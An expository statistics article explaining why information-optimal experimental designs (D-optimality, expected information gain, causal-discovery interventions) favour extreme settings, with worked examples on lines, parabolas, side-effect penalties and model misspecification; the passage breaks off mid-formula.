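# Why information-optimal experiments gravitate to extreme interventions

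## How the information in an experiment is measured

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose which data to collect, for example where to place a sensor or which doses to include in a trial. The usual method is to score each possible experiment by how much the experimenter would learn from it, then search for the one with the highest score. That experiment is often at the edge of what the experimenter allows, with the heaviest load or the largest dose on the list.

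An experimenter has a machine with one dial, which runs from −10 to 10 and is normally set to zero. Turning the dial changes an output, which she reads off a noisy meter. She wants to learn only how strongly the output responds to the dial, and she has time for one reading.

The settings she can choose, from −10 to 10, form the *design region*, and a setting at which she takes a reading is a *design point*. Turning the dial is an *intervention* because she sets a variable to a chosen value instead of only observing it. The *amplitude* of a disturbance is its size measured from the system's normal state, which here is the dial's distance from zero. An *extreme intervention* is one at or near the limit of the design region. If she leaves the choice of setting to a rule or program, that is the *selector*.

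An experimenter needs a model to compare settings before she takes any readings. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), a long survey of the field, starts from a statistical model that gives a probability to every possible outcome y, given the unknown parameters θ and the design ξ, which is the full set of chosen design points. For the machine, the model can be as simple as y = θx + noise, where x is the dial setting, θ is the unknown strength of the response and the noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σ². The experimenter's *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what she believes about θ before the experiment. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the reading to give the *posterior*, which describes what she believes afterwards.

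### The information matrix and D-optimality

The classical measures of information do without a prior. Take a linear model with several parameters, in which the expected reading at x is f(x)ᵀθ. Here f(x) is a list of known numbers, which for a straight line would be 1 and x. If the errors are independent and all have variance σ², then n readings give the matrix

F = (1/σ²) [ f(x₁)f(x₁)ᵀ + … + f(xₙ)f(xₙ)ᵀ ].

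This is the *information matrix*, or Fisher information, with one row and one column for each parameter. Its inverse is the covariance matrix of the least-squares estimates, so a large F means precise estimates. The formula doesn't include the readings or the true θ, so the experimenter can calculate F for any plan before running the experiment.

To rank designs, the experimenter needs to reduce the matrix F to a single number. *D-optimality* uses the determinant and chooses the design with the largest det F. The confidence region for the parameters is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det F), so a D-optimal design leaves the smallest joint uncertainty. The statistician Jack Kiefer introduced the convention of naming such criteria by letters in 1958. A-optimality, for example, minimises the average variance of the estimates, and E-optimality minimises the variance of the worst-estimated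 combination of parameters. Huan and colleagues point out that changing the units of the parameters does not change the D-optimal design, which is not generally true of the other criteria.

F is less convenient outside linear models with Gaussian noise. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) stress in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that F then depends on the true values of θ, which the experiment is supposed to find. An experimenter can plug in a best guess and ignore her uncertainty, or she can average over a prior, in which case, they argue, she has specified a Bayesian model anyway.

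### Lindley's criterion

The British statistician Dennis Lindley had already proposed a fully Bayesian measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He took it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and applied it to experiments like the one with the dial, whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, the average of −ln p over a probability distribution. A certain answer has entropy zero, and two equally likely answers have entropy ln 2, or 0.69 nats. (A *nat* is the unit of information when the logarithms are natural ones, and equals about 1.44 bits.) The information gain from a reading is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. Since nobody knows the reading in advance, Lindley's criterion averages the gain over all the readings that the model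 predicts, each with its predicted probability. The result is the *expected information gain*, or EIG:

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − H(θ | y, ξ),

where H(θ) is the entropy of the prior and H(θ | y, ξ) the average entropy of the posterior.

A single outcome can increase uncertainty. For example, if a doctor is 90 per cent sure of a diagnosis and a test result leaves the odds even, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. But the expected reduction in entropy, averaged over all possible outcomes, is never negative, and it is zero only if the data have no bearing on θ.

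EIG is also the *mutual information* between the parameters and the data, a quantity from Shannon's theory that measures how far two variables are from being independent. The reason is Bayes' rule. For any fixed design,

p(θ | y) / p(θ) = p(y | θ) / p(y) = p(y, θ) / [ p(y) p(θ) ].

The average logarithm of the ratio on the left is the EIG. The average logarithm of the ratio on the right is the definition of mutual information. The ratios are equal, so their averages are too. And since the ratio on the right treats y and θ alike, the two can change places:

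EIG(ξ) = H(y | ξ) − H(y | θ, ξ).

In this form, H(y | ξ) is how unpredictable the reading is now, and H(y | θ, ξ) is how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew θ, when only the noise is left. If the noise is the same at every setting, the most informative experiment is the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. Statisticians call choosing experiments this way maximum entropy sampling. This suggests why large disturbances score well. When the dial is near zero, every plausible value of θ predicts nearly the same reading. The predictions spread out far from zero, so one reading can be enough to tell them apart.

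The EIG is hard to calculate in most models because it usually requires one layer of simulation inside another. Much recent work tries to reduce this computation. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (Dinkel, Ana and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing from a finite list of designs, such as a set of load configurations on a test rig. The method compares designs only by EIG. It roughly estimates the EIG of every design, drops those that are probably inferior, and uses more computation on the rest until one is left.

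### The linear case, and the dial

With a linear model, Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the simulation becomes unnecessary. Write C for the covariance matrix of the prior. The covariance of the posterior is then (F + C⁻¹)⁻¹, whatever the reading turns out to be: the data move the centre of the posterior but do not affect its width. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its covariance determinant, plus a constant. Subtracting posterior from prior gives

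EIG = ½ ln det C − ½ ln det (F + C⁻¹)⁻¹ = ½ ln det (I + CF),

with I the identity matrix. Alexanderian (2022), in *A brief note on the Bayesian D-optimality criterion*, reaches the same determinants by a longer road, through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. That divergence has extra terms for the shift of the centre and the change of shape, and he shows that on average they cancel exactly.

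Since C is fixed before the experiment, maximising EIG is equivalent to maximising det (F + C⁻¹). This differs from det F only by the added C⁻¹, which is why EIG in the linear case is called Bayesian D-optimality. The prior acts like a batch of earlier measurements. Chaloner and Verdinelli note in their 1995 review, *Bayesian Experimental Design*, that the algebra is identical to that of adding new runs to an old experiment. *cvxoptdes* (2026), on design software for R, uses the equivalence for active learning, in which a program extends a data set as it goes. If the prior is vague or there are many readings, C⁻¹ hardly matters and the two criteria favour nearly the same designs.

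For the machine all the matrices shrink to single numbers. F is x²/σ² and C is the prior variance of θ. Let s stand for the prior variance divided by the noise variance, and the formula becomes

EIG(x) = ½ ln(1 + s x²).

With s = 1, a setting of 1 yields 0.35 nats. A setting of 10 yields 2.31 nats and cuts the variance of θ to about a hundredth of what it was. The curve flattens, since at high settings each doubling of x adds only about 0.69 nats, but it never turns down. The experimenter should go to the end of the dial, and either end will do, because only the square of x counts. If the dial went to 100 she should go to 100. (A line with an unknown intercept as well as an unknown slope needs more than one design point, and the proof that the ends still win is a little longer.)

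Taking n readings at the same setting replaces s x² with n s x², so one reading at 10 gives as much information as a hundred readings at 1. When readings are slow or expensive, using a larger setting can therefore save a lot of time or money.

This result does not depend on the logarithm or on Shannon's particular notion of entropy. Huan and colleagues set out a minimal requirement for any information measure, due to the statistician Josep Ginebra. If the data from experiment A, with some random noise added, can reproduce the data from experiment B without any knowledge of θ, then A must score at least as high as B. Dividing a reading at 10 by 10 gives θ plus noise with variance σ²/100. Adding independent noise with variance 0.99σ² then makes the result statistically indistinguishable from a reading at 1. No such procedure works in the other direction. Every measure that meets the requirement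 therefore ranks the larger setting at least as high.

The argument depends on the model's assumptions that the response stays proportional to x, even at extreme settings, and that the noise does not grow with the setting. Rainforth and colleagues concede that the whole method is only as good as the match between the model and the process that generates the data. Experimenters often have the least experience with extreme settings to draw on when checking that match.

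### Side effects and the choice of utility

A *side effect* is any consequence of running an experiment other than the data it yields. At setting 10 the machine may overheat, wear out a bearing or trip the power for the rest of the building. None of this appears in det F, which depends on the design points and the noise, or in the EIG, which depends on the prior and the model of the readings. Two designs that are expected to yield the same data get the same score even if one of them destroys the laboratory, and a destructive design ranks above a safe one if its EIG is even a thousandth of a nat higher.

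The same event can both provide data and be a side effect of the experiment. Chaloner and Verdinelli describe a laboratory at the University of Minnesota that tested the potency of drug batches on mice. A typical experiment gave each of six doses to ten mice and counted the survivors after a week. At the high doses, 80 or 90 per cent of the animals usually died. An information criterion would account for these deaths only through the survivor count, not as a side effect.

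A selector that plans several experiments ahead is a partial exception. It will tend to avoid settings that break the machine, because a broken machine gives no further readings. But it counts this damage only as lost data, and it still ignores damage to anything it does not need for later measurements.

Bayesian design theory doesn't require any of this. In the decision-theoretic form that Lindley later gave it, the experimenter defines a utility u(ξ, y, θ), the value of running design ξ and seeing y when the truth is θ, and picks the design with the highest average utility over y and θ. Information gain is one choice of u. Because u depends on the design, it can also include the price of the equipment or what happens to the mice. Averaging the utility is also a choice. *Mean–Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2026) describes it as risk-neutral,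 which means that a design whose utility varies widely can score the same as one whose utility is steady.

Statisticians have used this freedom for decades. Brooks added costs to his criterion in the 1970s, and Verdinelli and Kadane in 1992 weighed information against the total output of the experiment. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) weighs the information from each experiment in a series against its cost and gives a rule for when to stop. A selection rule that weighs information against harm or expense in this way is called a *penalised criterion*. Even a crude penalty can move the optimum a long way. With s = 1, subtracting 0.3 nats for every unit on the dial lowers the best setting from 10 to 3.

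Most of these costs, however, fall on the experimenter. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) scores experiments designed by AI research agents in nats per unit of cost. It counts the costs of setup, interventions and replication, and gives no credit for a reading that exceeds the budget. Costs to others would count only if someone thought to add a term for them and gave it a value. Otherwise, only the design region, the limits the experimenter set before the search began, protects the surroundings.

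Two questions remain. The first is when the most informative experiment lies at the limit of the design region. It does for the machine with one dial, but not in every case. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) gives a linear example, with Gaussian noise and a design region from 0 to 1, in which the best setting is 1 for learning the parameter of interest but ½ for learning all the parameters together. The second question is what happens to everything outside the data when a selector based only on information chooses an experiment at the limit.

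## Fitting a line, where the best measurements lie at the ends

The machine with one dial had a single unknown because its output was zero at setting zero. Most straight lines have two unknowns, the *intercept* β₀, which is the output at zero, and the *slope* β₁, which is the strength of the response. The expected reading at setting x is β₀ + β₁x. Infinitely many lines fit a single reading, so the experimenter needs at least two different settings and must decide how far apart to put them.

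She would normally fit the line by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared distance to the readings. The estimated slope is then a weighted sum of the readings y₁, …, yₙ:

b₁ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄) yᵢ / S, where S = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

and x̄ is the average setting. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², each reading adds σ² times the square of its weight to the variance of b₁. The total is

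Var(b₁) = σ² Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / S² = σ² / S.

The precision of the slope therefore depends only on the noise and on S, which measures how widely the settings are spread.

### Ends against an even spread

Suppose the design region goes from −1 to 1 and the experimenter makes n *runs*, where a run is one measurement at one setting. S can also be written as Σxᵢ² − n x̄². No xᵢ² exceeds 1, so S cannot exceed n. It reaches n only if every run is at −1 or 1 and the average setting is zero, which means half the runs are at each end. With ten runs split this way, the variance of the estimated slope is σ²/10.

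Many people would space the runs evenly instead, at −1, −7/9, −5/9 and so on up to 1. That gives S = 4.07 and a variance of σ²/4.07, about 2.45 times the variance with all ten runs at the ends. The two end runs contribute about half of S, while the four runs nearest the middle contribute 6 per cent. An evenly spaced design would need 28 runs to match the variance of ten runs at the ends.

If the region goes from −a to a, the largest possible S is n a², which gives the slope a precision (one divided by its variance) of n a²/σ². Doubling the range cuts the number of runs needed for a given precision to a quarter, so ten runs at ±2 give the same precision as forty at ±1.

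The normal state of a system often lies at one end of the range, as with a heater that can be set anywhere from off to full power. The best design still puts half the runs at each end, so half leave the heater off, much like the control group in a trial, and half use full power. Because the intercept is unknown, estimating the slope requires comparing responses at two settings, and the runs with the heater off provide one of them.

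### The equivalence theorem

D-optimality gives the same design, since for a line det F = nS/σ⁴. In more complicated models there are too many designs to compare one by one, so an experimenter who has found a good design can't easily tell whether a better one exists. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960) gave a test for this in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*.

They describe a design by the share of the runs at each setting, ξ(x), and ignore for the moment that the number of runs must be whole. The information matrix per run, leaving out the factor 1/σ², is

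M = Σ ξ(x) f(x) f(x)ᵀ.

Once the experimenter has fitted the model, she can predict the average reading at any setting, including settings she never tried. The variance of that prediction is (σ²/n) d(x), where

d(x) = f(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(x).

For a model with k parameters, the *equivalence theorem* states that the following conditions hold for exactly the same designs:

- the design maximises det M, so it is D-optimal;
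- the design makes the largest value of d(x) in the region as small as possible;
- the largest value of d(x) in the region is exactly k.

The third condition is the useful one, because the experimenter can check it by plotting a single curve.

The proof starts from the fact that d(x), averaged over the design's own runs, always equals k, so its largest value is at least k. Kiefer and Wolfowitz differentiate ln det M and find that moving a small share of the runs to a setting x changes it at the rate d(x) − k. If d(x) is above k anywhere, moving some runs there improves the design. If it isn't, no small move helps, and because ln det M is a concave function of the design, no large move helps either.

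The theorem also shows where the runs must be. In a D-optimal design, d(x) never exceeds k and averages k over the runs, so every run must be at a setting where d(x) equals k. Harman and Rosa (2025) describe this geometrically in *Removal of Redundant Candidate Points for the Exact D-Optimal Design Problem*. If the vectors f(x) for all permitted settings and their mirror images are enclosed in the smallest possible ellipsoid, the vectors for the best runs all lie on its surface. This may not hold when the design must consist of a small whole number of runs, but Harman and Rosa prove that with enough runs the best settings still lie where d(x) = k. They use related conditions to remove settings from lists of up to 100 million candidates before searching for a design.

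For the line, f(x) has the entries 1 and x, and k = 2. Half the runs at each end make M the identity matrix, so

d(x) = 1 + x².

This is at most 2 on the region from −1 to 1 and reaches 2 only at the ends, so the design passes the test. Ten evenly spaced runs fail because they give d(x) = 1 + 2.45x², which is 3.45 at the ends. Moving runs toward the ends, where d(x) is largest, would improve that design.

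A parabola adds a term β₂x² and has three parameters. The natural guess is to use the ends and the middle. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that when a D-optimal design has as many design points as there are parameters, each point gets an equal share, so the guess becomes a third of the runs at each of −1, 0 and 1. The calculation gives

d(x) = 3 − 4.5x² + 4.5x⁴.

The curve equals 3 at all three design points and dips to 1.875 between them, so this design is the best. A third of the runs now leave the dial at zero because the experimenter can't measure a bend without a reading in the middle. The other two-thirds stay at the limits, and she has an even stronger reason to widen the range. On a region from −a to a, the variance of the curvature estimate is 4.5σ²/(n a⁴), so doubling the range cuts the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 16.

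### Several factors and the corners of a box

Experiments often have several dials, which statisticians call *factors*. If each factor can be set anywhere from −1 to 1, the design region is a square for two factors, a cube for three and a higher-dimensional box for more. In a linear model, the expected reading is β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, with one slope for each factor.

For such a model, d(x) is a quadratic function of the factors that curves upwards in every direction (it is strictly convex, because M⁻¹ is positive definite). At any setting that is not a corner of the box, at least one factor lies strictly between its limits, so the experimenter can move it a little in either direction. Because d(x) curves upwards, one of those moves must increase it, so the setting can't be a maximum. Every run of a D-optimal design is at the maximum of d(x), so every run must be at a corner, and we can conclude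 this without first finding the design.

The same argument applies to a selector that picks one reading at a time by expected information gain (EIG). If C is the covariance matrix of the experimenter's current beliefs about the parameters, the EIG of the next reading is ½ ln(1 + f(x)ᵀCf(x)/σ²). The expression inside the logarithm curves upwards in the same way, so the best next reading is at a corner whatever the earlier readings were.

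The best measurements lie at the ends even when the model includes products of different factors, such as x₁x₂, because it is still a straight line in each factor when the others are fixed. This changes if the model has squared terms, as the parabola shows, or if the response levels off at high settings, as it does for many drugs.

A corner is an extreme intervention in every factor at once, but the experimenter may not need all the corners. In Harman, Filová and Rosa (2023), *The Polytope of Optimal Approximate Designs*, the opening example is a linear model in three factors on a cube. Equal shares at all eight corners are D-optimal. So are equal shares at only four, such as

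(−1, −1, −1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1).

The other four corners do just as well, and so does any mixture of the two sets, because all these designs have the same information matrix. Harman and colleagues recommend considering all of them before choosing one, since a design with few settings can be cheaper to run and one with many can be better for checking the model.

The choice can also affect safety. None of the four corners listed above has all three factors at their maximum. If that combination is dangerous, the experimenter can use these corners to avoid it without losing any information. A selector that scores designs only by det M could still choose a design that includes it, because the tied designs have the same score.

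### What the last part of the range adds

Precision keeps growing with the square of the amplitude, but expected information gain grows much more slowly. Go back to the dial from −10 to 10 with a known intercept, and suppose the experimenter now has a better meter, so that her prior variance is 100 times the noise variance. With s = 100, the EIG of one reading is

EIG(x) = ½ ln(1 + 100x²).

The information is 3.45 nats at x = 3.16 and 4.61 nats at x = 10. The last two-thirds of the dial therefore adds 1.15 nats, a third more information, while x² rises tenfold, from 10 to 100. In many electrical devices, heat grows with the square of the voltage, so gaining the last quarter of the information could produce ten times as much heat. A selector that considers only information would still choose x = 10, because it gives more information than any lower setting.

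As with the noisier meter, a small penalty changes the best setting. Subtracting 0.05 nats for every unit of x² lowers it to 3.16, where the score is 2.95. At 10 the score is −0.39, which is worse than not running the experiment.

She can also get the missing 1.15 nats without going above 3.16. Ten readings at 3.16 give the same information as one at 10, since n x² is 100 in both cases. Which plan does less damage depends on how damage grows with the setting:

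- If it grows with x², the total is the same either way.
- If it grows faster than x², many gentle runs do less damage than one violent run. A part that breaks only above some threshold is an extreme case, and the gentle runs may then do no damage at all.
- If it grows more slowly than x², or if each run carries a fixed cost such as an hour's lost production, a few large disturbances are better.

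A selector that plans only one reading can't make this comparison. A selector with a fixed number of readings will take them all at the limit, because each reading gives the most information there.

### A criterion that loses the slope

An experimenter can also learn little from an extreme intervention. In 2016 Stephen Walker proposed a utility, *Fisher information gain*, whose expected value is the trace of the information matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), averaged over the prior. The trace is much easier to compute than the EIG. Overstall (2020), in *Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments*, shows that maximising this expected utility can leave the experimenter unable to estimate her model.

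The trace of a sum of matrices is the sum of their traces, so each run's score doesn't depend on where the other runs are. For a line with Gaussian noise, the score of a run at x is proportional to 1 + x², so the best plan is to put every run as far from zero as possible. If the region is −1 to 1, both ends score the same, so with ten runs it is optimal to put five at each end or all ten at one end.

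On an asymmetric region the tie disappears. If the dial goes from −1 to 2, the trace criterion puts all ten runs at 2. With σ = 1 the trace is 50, against 35 for an equal split between the ends. But S is now zero, so the variance of the slope is infinite. The readings determine only β₀ + 2β₁, not the two parameters separately. Statisticians call such a model *non-identifiable*, meaning that different parameter values predict exactly the same data. The problem is visible in the determinant, det F, which is 0 for the ten runs at 2 and 225 for the equal split.

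A Bayesian with a proper prior will still get a posterior, but she can mistake information from her prior for information from the data. Once she knows β₀ + 2β₁, the data add nothing about β₁ alone, so any remaining preference for one slope over another comes from her prior.

Overstall finds the same fault in other models. A model with an intercept and a squared term is never identifiable under the trace criterion, because x² has the same value at every chosen setting. In a standard model of how an organism takes up and excretes a substance over 24 hours, the criterion puts every measurement at hour 24, and one time is too few to estimate the model's two unknown rates. He concedes that none of this matters if the trace expresses what the experimenter wants and she analyses the data as a Bayesian, but he advises caution in using it as a default.

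When fitting a line, D-optimality and the trace criterion both place the runs at the limits of the region. D-optimality maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which is large only if the runs also differ in ways that let the parameters be estimated separately. The trace criterion has no such requirement, so an experimenter could make ten extreme runs at the same end, with all their side effects, and still be unable to estimate the slope.

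### When the line is the wrong model

The argument for measuring only at the ends depends on the response being a straight line. Suppose it has a slight curve, β₂x², that the experimenter has left out of her model. The curve adds the same amount, β₂, to the output at −1 and at 1. Her estimate of the slope will still be right on average, but her estimate of the intercept, which is also her prediction for the middle of the region, will be off by β₂ on average. More runs at the ends won't reveal the error, because a straight line can always pass exactly through the average readings at two points.

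In *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, Box and Draper (1959) base their theory of design on the assumption that the model is "always to some extent incorrect". They separate the *operability region*, where experiments are possible, from a smaller *region of interest*, where the experimenter wants the fitted line to be accurate. They look for the design that minimises the line's average squared error over the region of interest.

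This error has two parts. One is variance, which comes from noise in the readings. The other is bias, which comes from using a line where the truth is a curve. Let the region of interest go from −1 to 1, and let c be the average of x² over the runs. For a design that is symmetric about zero,

average variance = (σ²/n) [1 + 1/(3c)],

average squared bias = β₂² [(c − 1/3)² + 4/45].

The variance always falls as c grows, so an experimenter who cares only about variance should spread her runs to the limits of the operability region. Box and Draper think this contradicts common sense. The bias is smallest at c = 1/3, which she can get by placing half the runs at −0.58 and half at 0.58.

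The best compromise is much closer to 0.58 than to the limits. Box and Draper measure the spread of a design by √c, the root mean square distance of its runs from the centre. If variance and bias contribute equally to the error, the best spread is 0.62. Even if variance contributes four times as much as bias, the best spread is only 0.72. They suggest that an experimenter who has to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore the variance.

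The more runs there are, the less curvature it takes to make the ends a bad choice. According to the formulas, with ten runs ±0.58 beats ±1 once β₂ exceeds about 0.39σ. With a hundred runs the threshold is 0.12σ, because extra runs reduce the variance but not the bias. An experimenter with plenty of data therefore has more reason to worry about whether a straight line is the right model.

Moving the runs inwards limits the error that curvature causes, but it doesn't reveal the curvature. At −0.58 and 0.58, curvature again adds the same amount to both averages, and a line again fits them perfectly. Box and Draper therefore also require the design to give a good chance of detecting a bad fit. For a given c, this requires some runs far out and others in the centre. The table compares four designs on the region from −1 to 1. The last column gives the amount that curvature adds, on average, to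 the squared distances between the readings and the fitted line. A test of fit relies on this increase as evidence of curvature.

| Where the runs go | Variance of slope, in σ²/n | Average variance of prediction, in σ²/n | Average squared bias, in β₂² | Evidence of curvature, in nβ₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each of −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Half at each of −0.58 and 0.58 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 0 |
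| A sixth at each of −1 and 1, the rest at 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| A third at each of −1, 0 and 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The second and third designs have the same c and so the same variance and bias, but only the third can reveal the curve. It also leaves the machine undisturbed in two-thirds of its runs, although the rest are at the limits. The fourth design, the best one for a parabola, estimates the slope more precisely but protects less against bias.

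Box and Draper's result applies to predicting the response over a region. They set aside the case where the experimenter knows the form of the law and only wants its parameters. If the line is a well-tested physical law, the ends remain the best place to measure. The figure of 0.58 is also relative to the size of the region of interest. If an experimenter wants to know how the machine behaves near its breaking point, the region must extend that far, and even the bias-minimising design will include large disturbances. The fraction also rises with the number of factors. For k factors and a spherical region, the root mean square distance from the centre is √(k/(k + 2)) of the radius, or 0.77 for three factors and 0.91 for ten.

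An experimenter who doubts her model has reason to use smaller disturbances even if she cares only about learning. Any protection this gives against side effects is accidental, because it depends on how curved the response is, which may be unrelated to how much harm a large setting does.

### Robust Bayesian design

Expected information gain is vulnerable to the same problem because calculating it uses the model twice, once to predict the readings and once to interpret them. Several recent methods are designed to make the criterion less sensitive to a wrong model.

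In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of design as a game. The experimenter picks a design, and an imagined opponent then distorts the model to make the data as uninformative as possible, within a fixed limit on the total distortion. The solution is a modified information gain with a parameter α between 0 and 1. The more the experimenter trusts the model, the closer α is to 1. When she updates on the data, she also raises the likelihood to the power α in Bayes' rule, so that each reading counts for less.

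One test fits a straight line on the region from −1 to 1. The experimenter assumes Gaussian noise, but the real noise has heavier tails and produces more outliers. With the ordinary criterion and its best design, the typical error of the estimates is 0.257. With the robust criterion at α = 0.056, it is 0.247, about 4 per cent lower. The choice of settings matters far more here than the choice of criterion, since random settings with ordinary Bayesian updating give an error of 0.682.

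For the dial with a known intercept, the robust criterion is ½ ln(1 + αsx²). This is smaller than the ordinary EIG but still rises all the way to the end of the dial, so the best setting stays there for every α. In another of the paper's tests, the robust criterion makes the design more lopsided. The experimenter divides 100 subjects between two variants of a treatment or product. The ordinary criterion puts 41 in the first group, and the robust criterion puts none there when α is 0.147 or below. The average error falls from 0.106 to 0.071 at α = 0.147, so the lopsided design combined with cautious updating works better in this test.

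*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function that can give less weight to suspicious readings, both when choosing experiments and when learning from them. The paper illustrates this with a search for two hidden sources of a signal on a plane. The ordinary criterion places measurements close to both sources when the model is right, but fails to locate either properly when some readings are corrupt. The robust version still gathers measurements around both sources despite the corrupt readings.

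Both papers test outliers and wrong assumptions about noise or random variation, but neither tests a straight line fitted to a curved response. Abdulsamad and colleagues mention work that adds a flexible component to the model, such as a *Gaussian process*, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. That comes closer to Box and Draper's concern because it doesn't require the experimenter to know the shape of the response. If she keeps the straight line and guards only against bad noise, the dial's most informative settings are still at its ends.

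## Learning cause and effect by intervening at the limits

The experimenter with the dial knew that the dial moves the output and not the other way round. In medicine or biology, she may have a list of variables that rise and fall together without being sure which cause which. Statisticians call finding this out *causal discovery*. They usually describe the answer with a *structural causal model*, which has an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes and a noise term.

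Suppose she studies how exercise, sleep and mood affect one another in a single volunteer. He records all three every day as differences from his own average. One possible model is

exercise = e₁,

sleep = a × exercise + e₂,

mood = b × sleep + e₃,

where the noise terms e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent. The numbers a and b are *edge weights*. If b is 1, an extra hour of sleep raises his mood by one point on average. An arrow from each cause to its effect gives the graph exercise → sleep → mood.

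His diary can't confirm the direction of the arrows. Suppose it shows that all three variables are correlated, but that exercise doesn't help her predict mood once she knows how long he slept. The graph above fits this pattern, but so do its reverse, mood → sleep → exercise, and a graph in which sleep causes both exercise and mood. If the noise is Gaussian with unknown variances, all three graphs can produce the same distribution of data, so she couldn't tell them apart even with a longer diary.

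An experiment can distinguish the three graphs. A *perfect intervention*, written do(sleep = u), replaces the equation for sleep with sleep = u and leaves the other equations unchanged. Only his mood then responds to u in the first graph, only his exercise responds in the reversed graph, and both respond in the third. A perfect intervention is an idealisation, since an alarm clock that cuts his sleep short may also annoy him and lower his mood directly.

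The experimenter now has to choose which variable to set and also what value to set it to. The second choice determines the amplitude.

### How many samples an experiment needs

*FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents an algorithm that starts with no data. In each round, it either observes the system passively or chooses one variable and the value to set it to, within a known range, and then receives one new sample. It should stop as early as possible and, with probability at least 1 − δ, return the true graph with every edge weight correct to within ε.

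The minimum number of samples that any such algorithm needs depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models. If model A is true, the divergence is the average evidence that one sample gives against model B, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the sample's probability under A to its probability under B. The divergence depends on the intervention, because some interventions make the predictions of A and B differ more than others do.

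An algorithm with an error rate of δ must give A's answer with probability at least 1 − δ when A is true, and at most δ when B is true. To behave so differently in the two cases, it must collect on average at least

kl(1 − δ, δ) = (1 − 2δ) ln[(1 − δ)/δ]

nats of evidence. For an error rate of 5 per cent this is 2.65 nats. Xu and Zhang's lower bound on the average number of samples is this figure divided by C, the evidence per sample that the best mix of interventions gives against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. The alternatives are all the models with a different graph, or with at least one edge weight that differs by 2ε or more. The distance is 2ε because no single estimate can be within ε of two values that far apart.

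C depends on the worst case, so a design scores well only if it gives evidence against every alternative. Expected information gain instead averages over a prior.

For the volunteer, suppose the experimenter already knows that sleep affects mood, and wants to tell an edge weight of 1 from 0.8. The noise in mood has variance 1. If she sets his sleep to u hours above or below his average, the two models predict average moods of u and 0.8u, and the divergence is

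(u − 0.8u)² / 2 = 0.02u².

The table shows how many nights she needs for an error rate of 5 per cent. The last column is for a simple test in which she fixes the number of nights in advance and checks which prediction is closer to the average mood.

| Change in sleep, in hours | Evidence per night, in nats | Lower bound on nights | Nights for the simple test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 530 | 1,083 |
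| 1 | 0.02 | 133 | 271 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 34 | 68 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 11 |
| 12 | 2.88 | 1 | 2 |

If his sleep has a natural variance of 1, passive observation gives 0.02 nats a night, the same as a one-hour intervention. A half-hour intervention is therefore less informative than passive observation. An experimenter who only wants to minimize the number of nights would prefer to cut his sleep by five hours on six nights.

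The formula doesn't limit her to cutting five hours of sleep. The bound keeps falling as the cut grows, and reaches a single night at 11.5 hours, which is impossible for someone who normally sleeps eight. The assumption that mood changes in proportion to sleep would probably fail long before that point.

By contrast, the lower bound rises only moderately if she demands much more certainty. Cutting the error rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent doubles it.

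### Why the two ends of each range are enough

Xu and Zhang prove in Proposition 4.1 that some optimal design uses only passive observation and the two endpoints of each variable's range. The algorithm can therefore ignore the infinitely many settings in between, which would otherwise make the search for the best mix difficult.

The proof begins with what an intervention does to the other variables. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, do(X = u) shifts their averages in proportion to u. Fixing X can change their variances and correlations compared with passive observation, but these are the same whatever value u she chooses. For any two models, the divergence per sample therefore has the form

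c + ½ q u²,

where c and q don't depend on u and q is never negative. The term c comes from differences in the variances and correlations that the two models predict, and the other term from differences in the averages.

This curve bends upwards, as in the argument for a line or a box of factors, so we can replace any run at an interior value with a random choice between the two ends, with probabilities that keep the average value the same. For a range from −1 to 5, a run at 2 becomes a fair coin toss between −1 and 5. The average of u² rises from 4 to 13, so the average evidence can't fall.

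The proof works for the whole problem because the same replacement doesn't reduce the evidence against any alternative model, so the experimenter doesn't need to know which alternative is hardest to rule out. With p variables, she has only 2p + 1 actions to consider.

Under the proposition, an optimal design need not be extreme. If two models predict the same averages at every u, then q is zero and a small intervention separates them as well as a large one. The two ends of the range can also differ in usefulness. Because u appears in the formula only as u², the end farther from zero is always at least as informative as the other. On the range from −1 to 5, a run at 5 gives at least as much evidence against any alternative as a run at −1.

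The term c matters when the experimenter wants to find the direction of an arrow. Suppose the volunteer's diary fits two models equally well. In one, sleep affects mood with a weight of 1, and both noise terms have variance 1. In the other, mood affects sleep. If she holds his sleep at u, the first model predicts an average mood of u with variance 1, and the second predicts an average of 0 with variance 2. When the first is true, the evidence against the second is

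0.10 + 0.25u²

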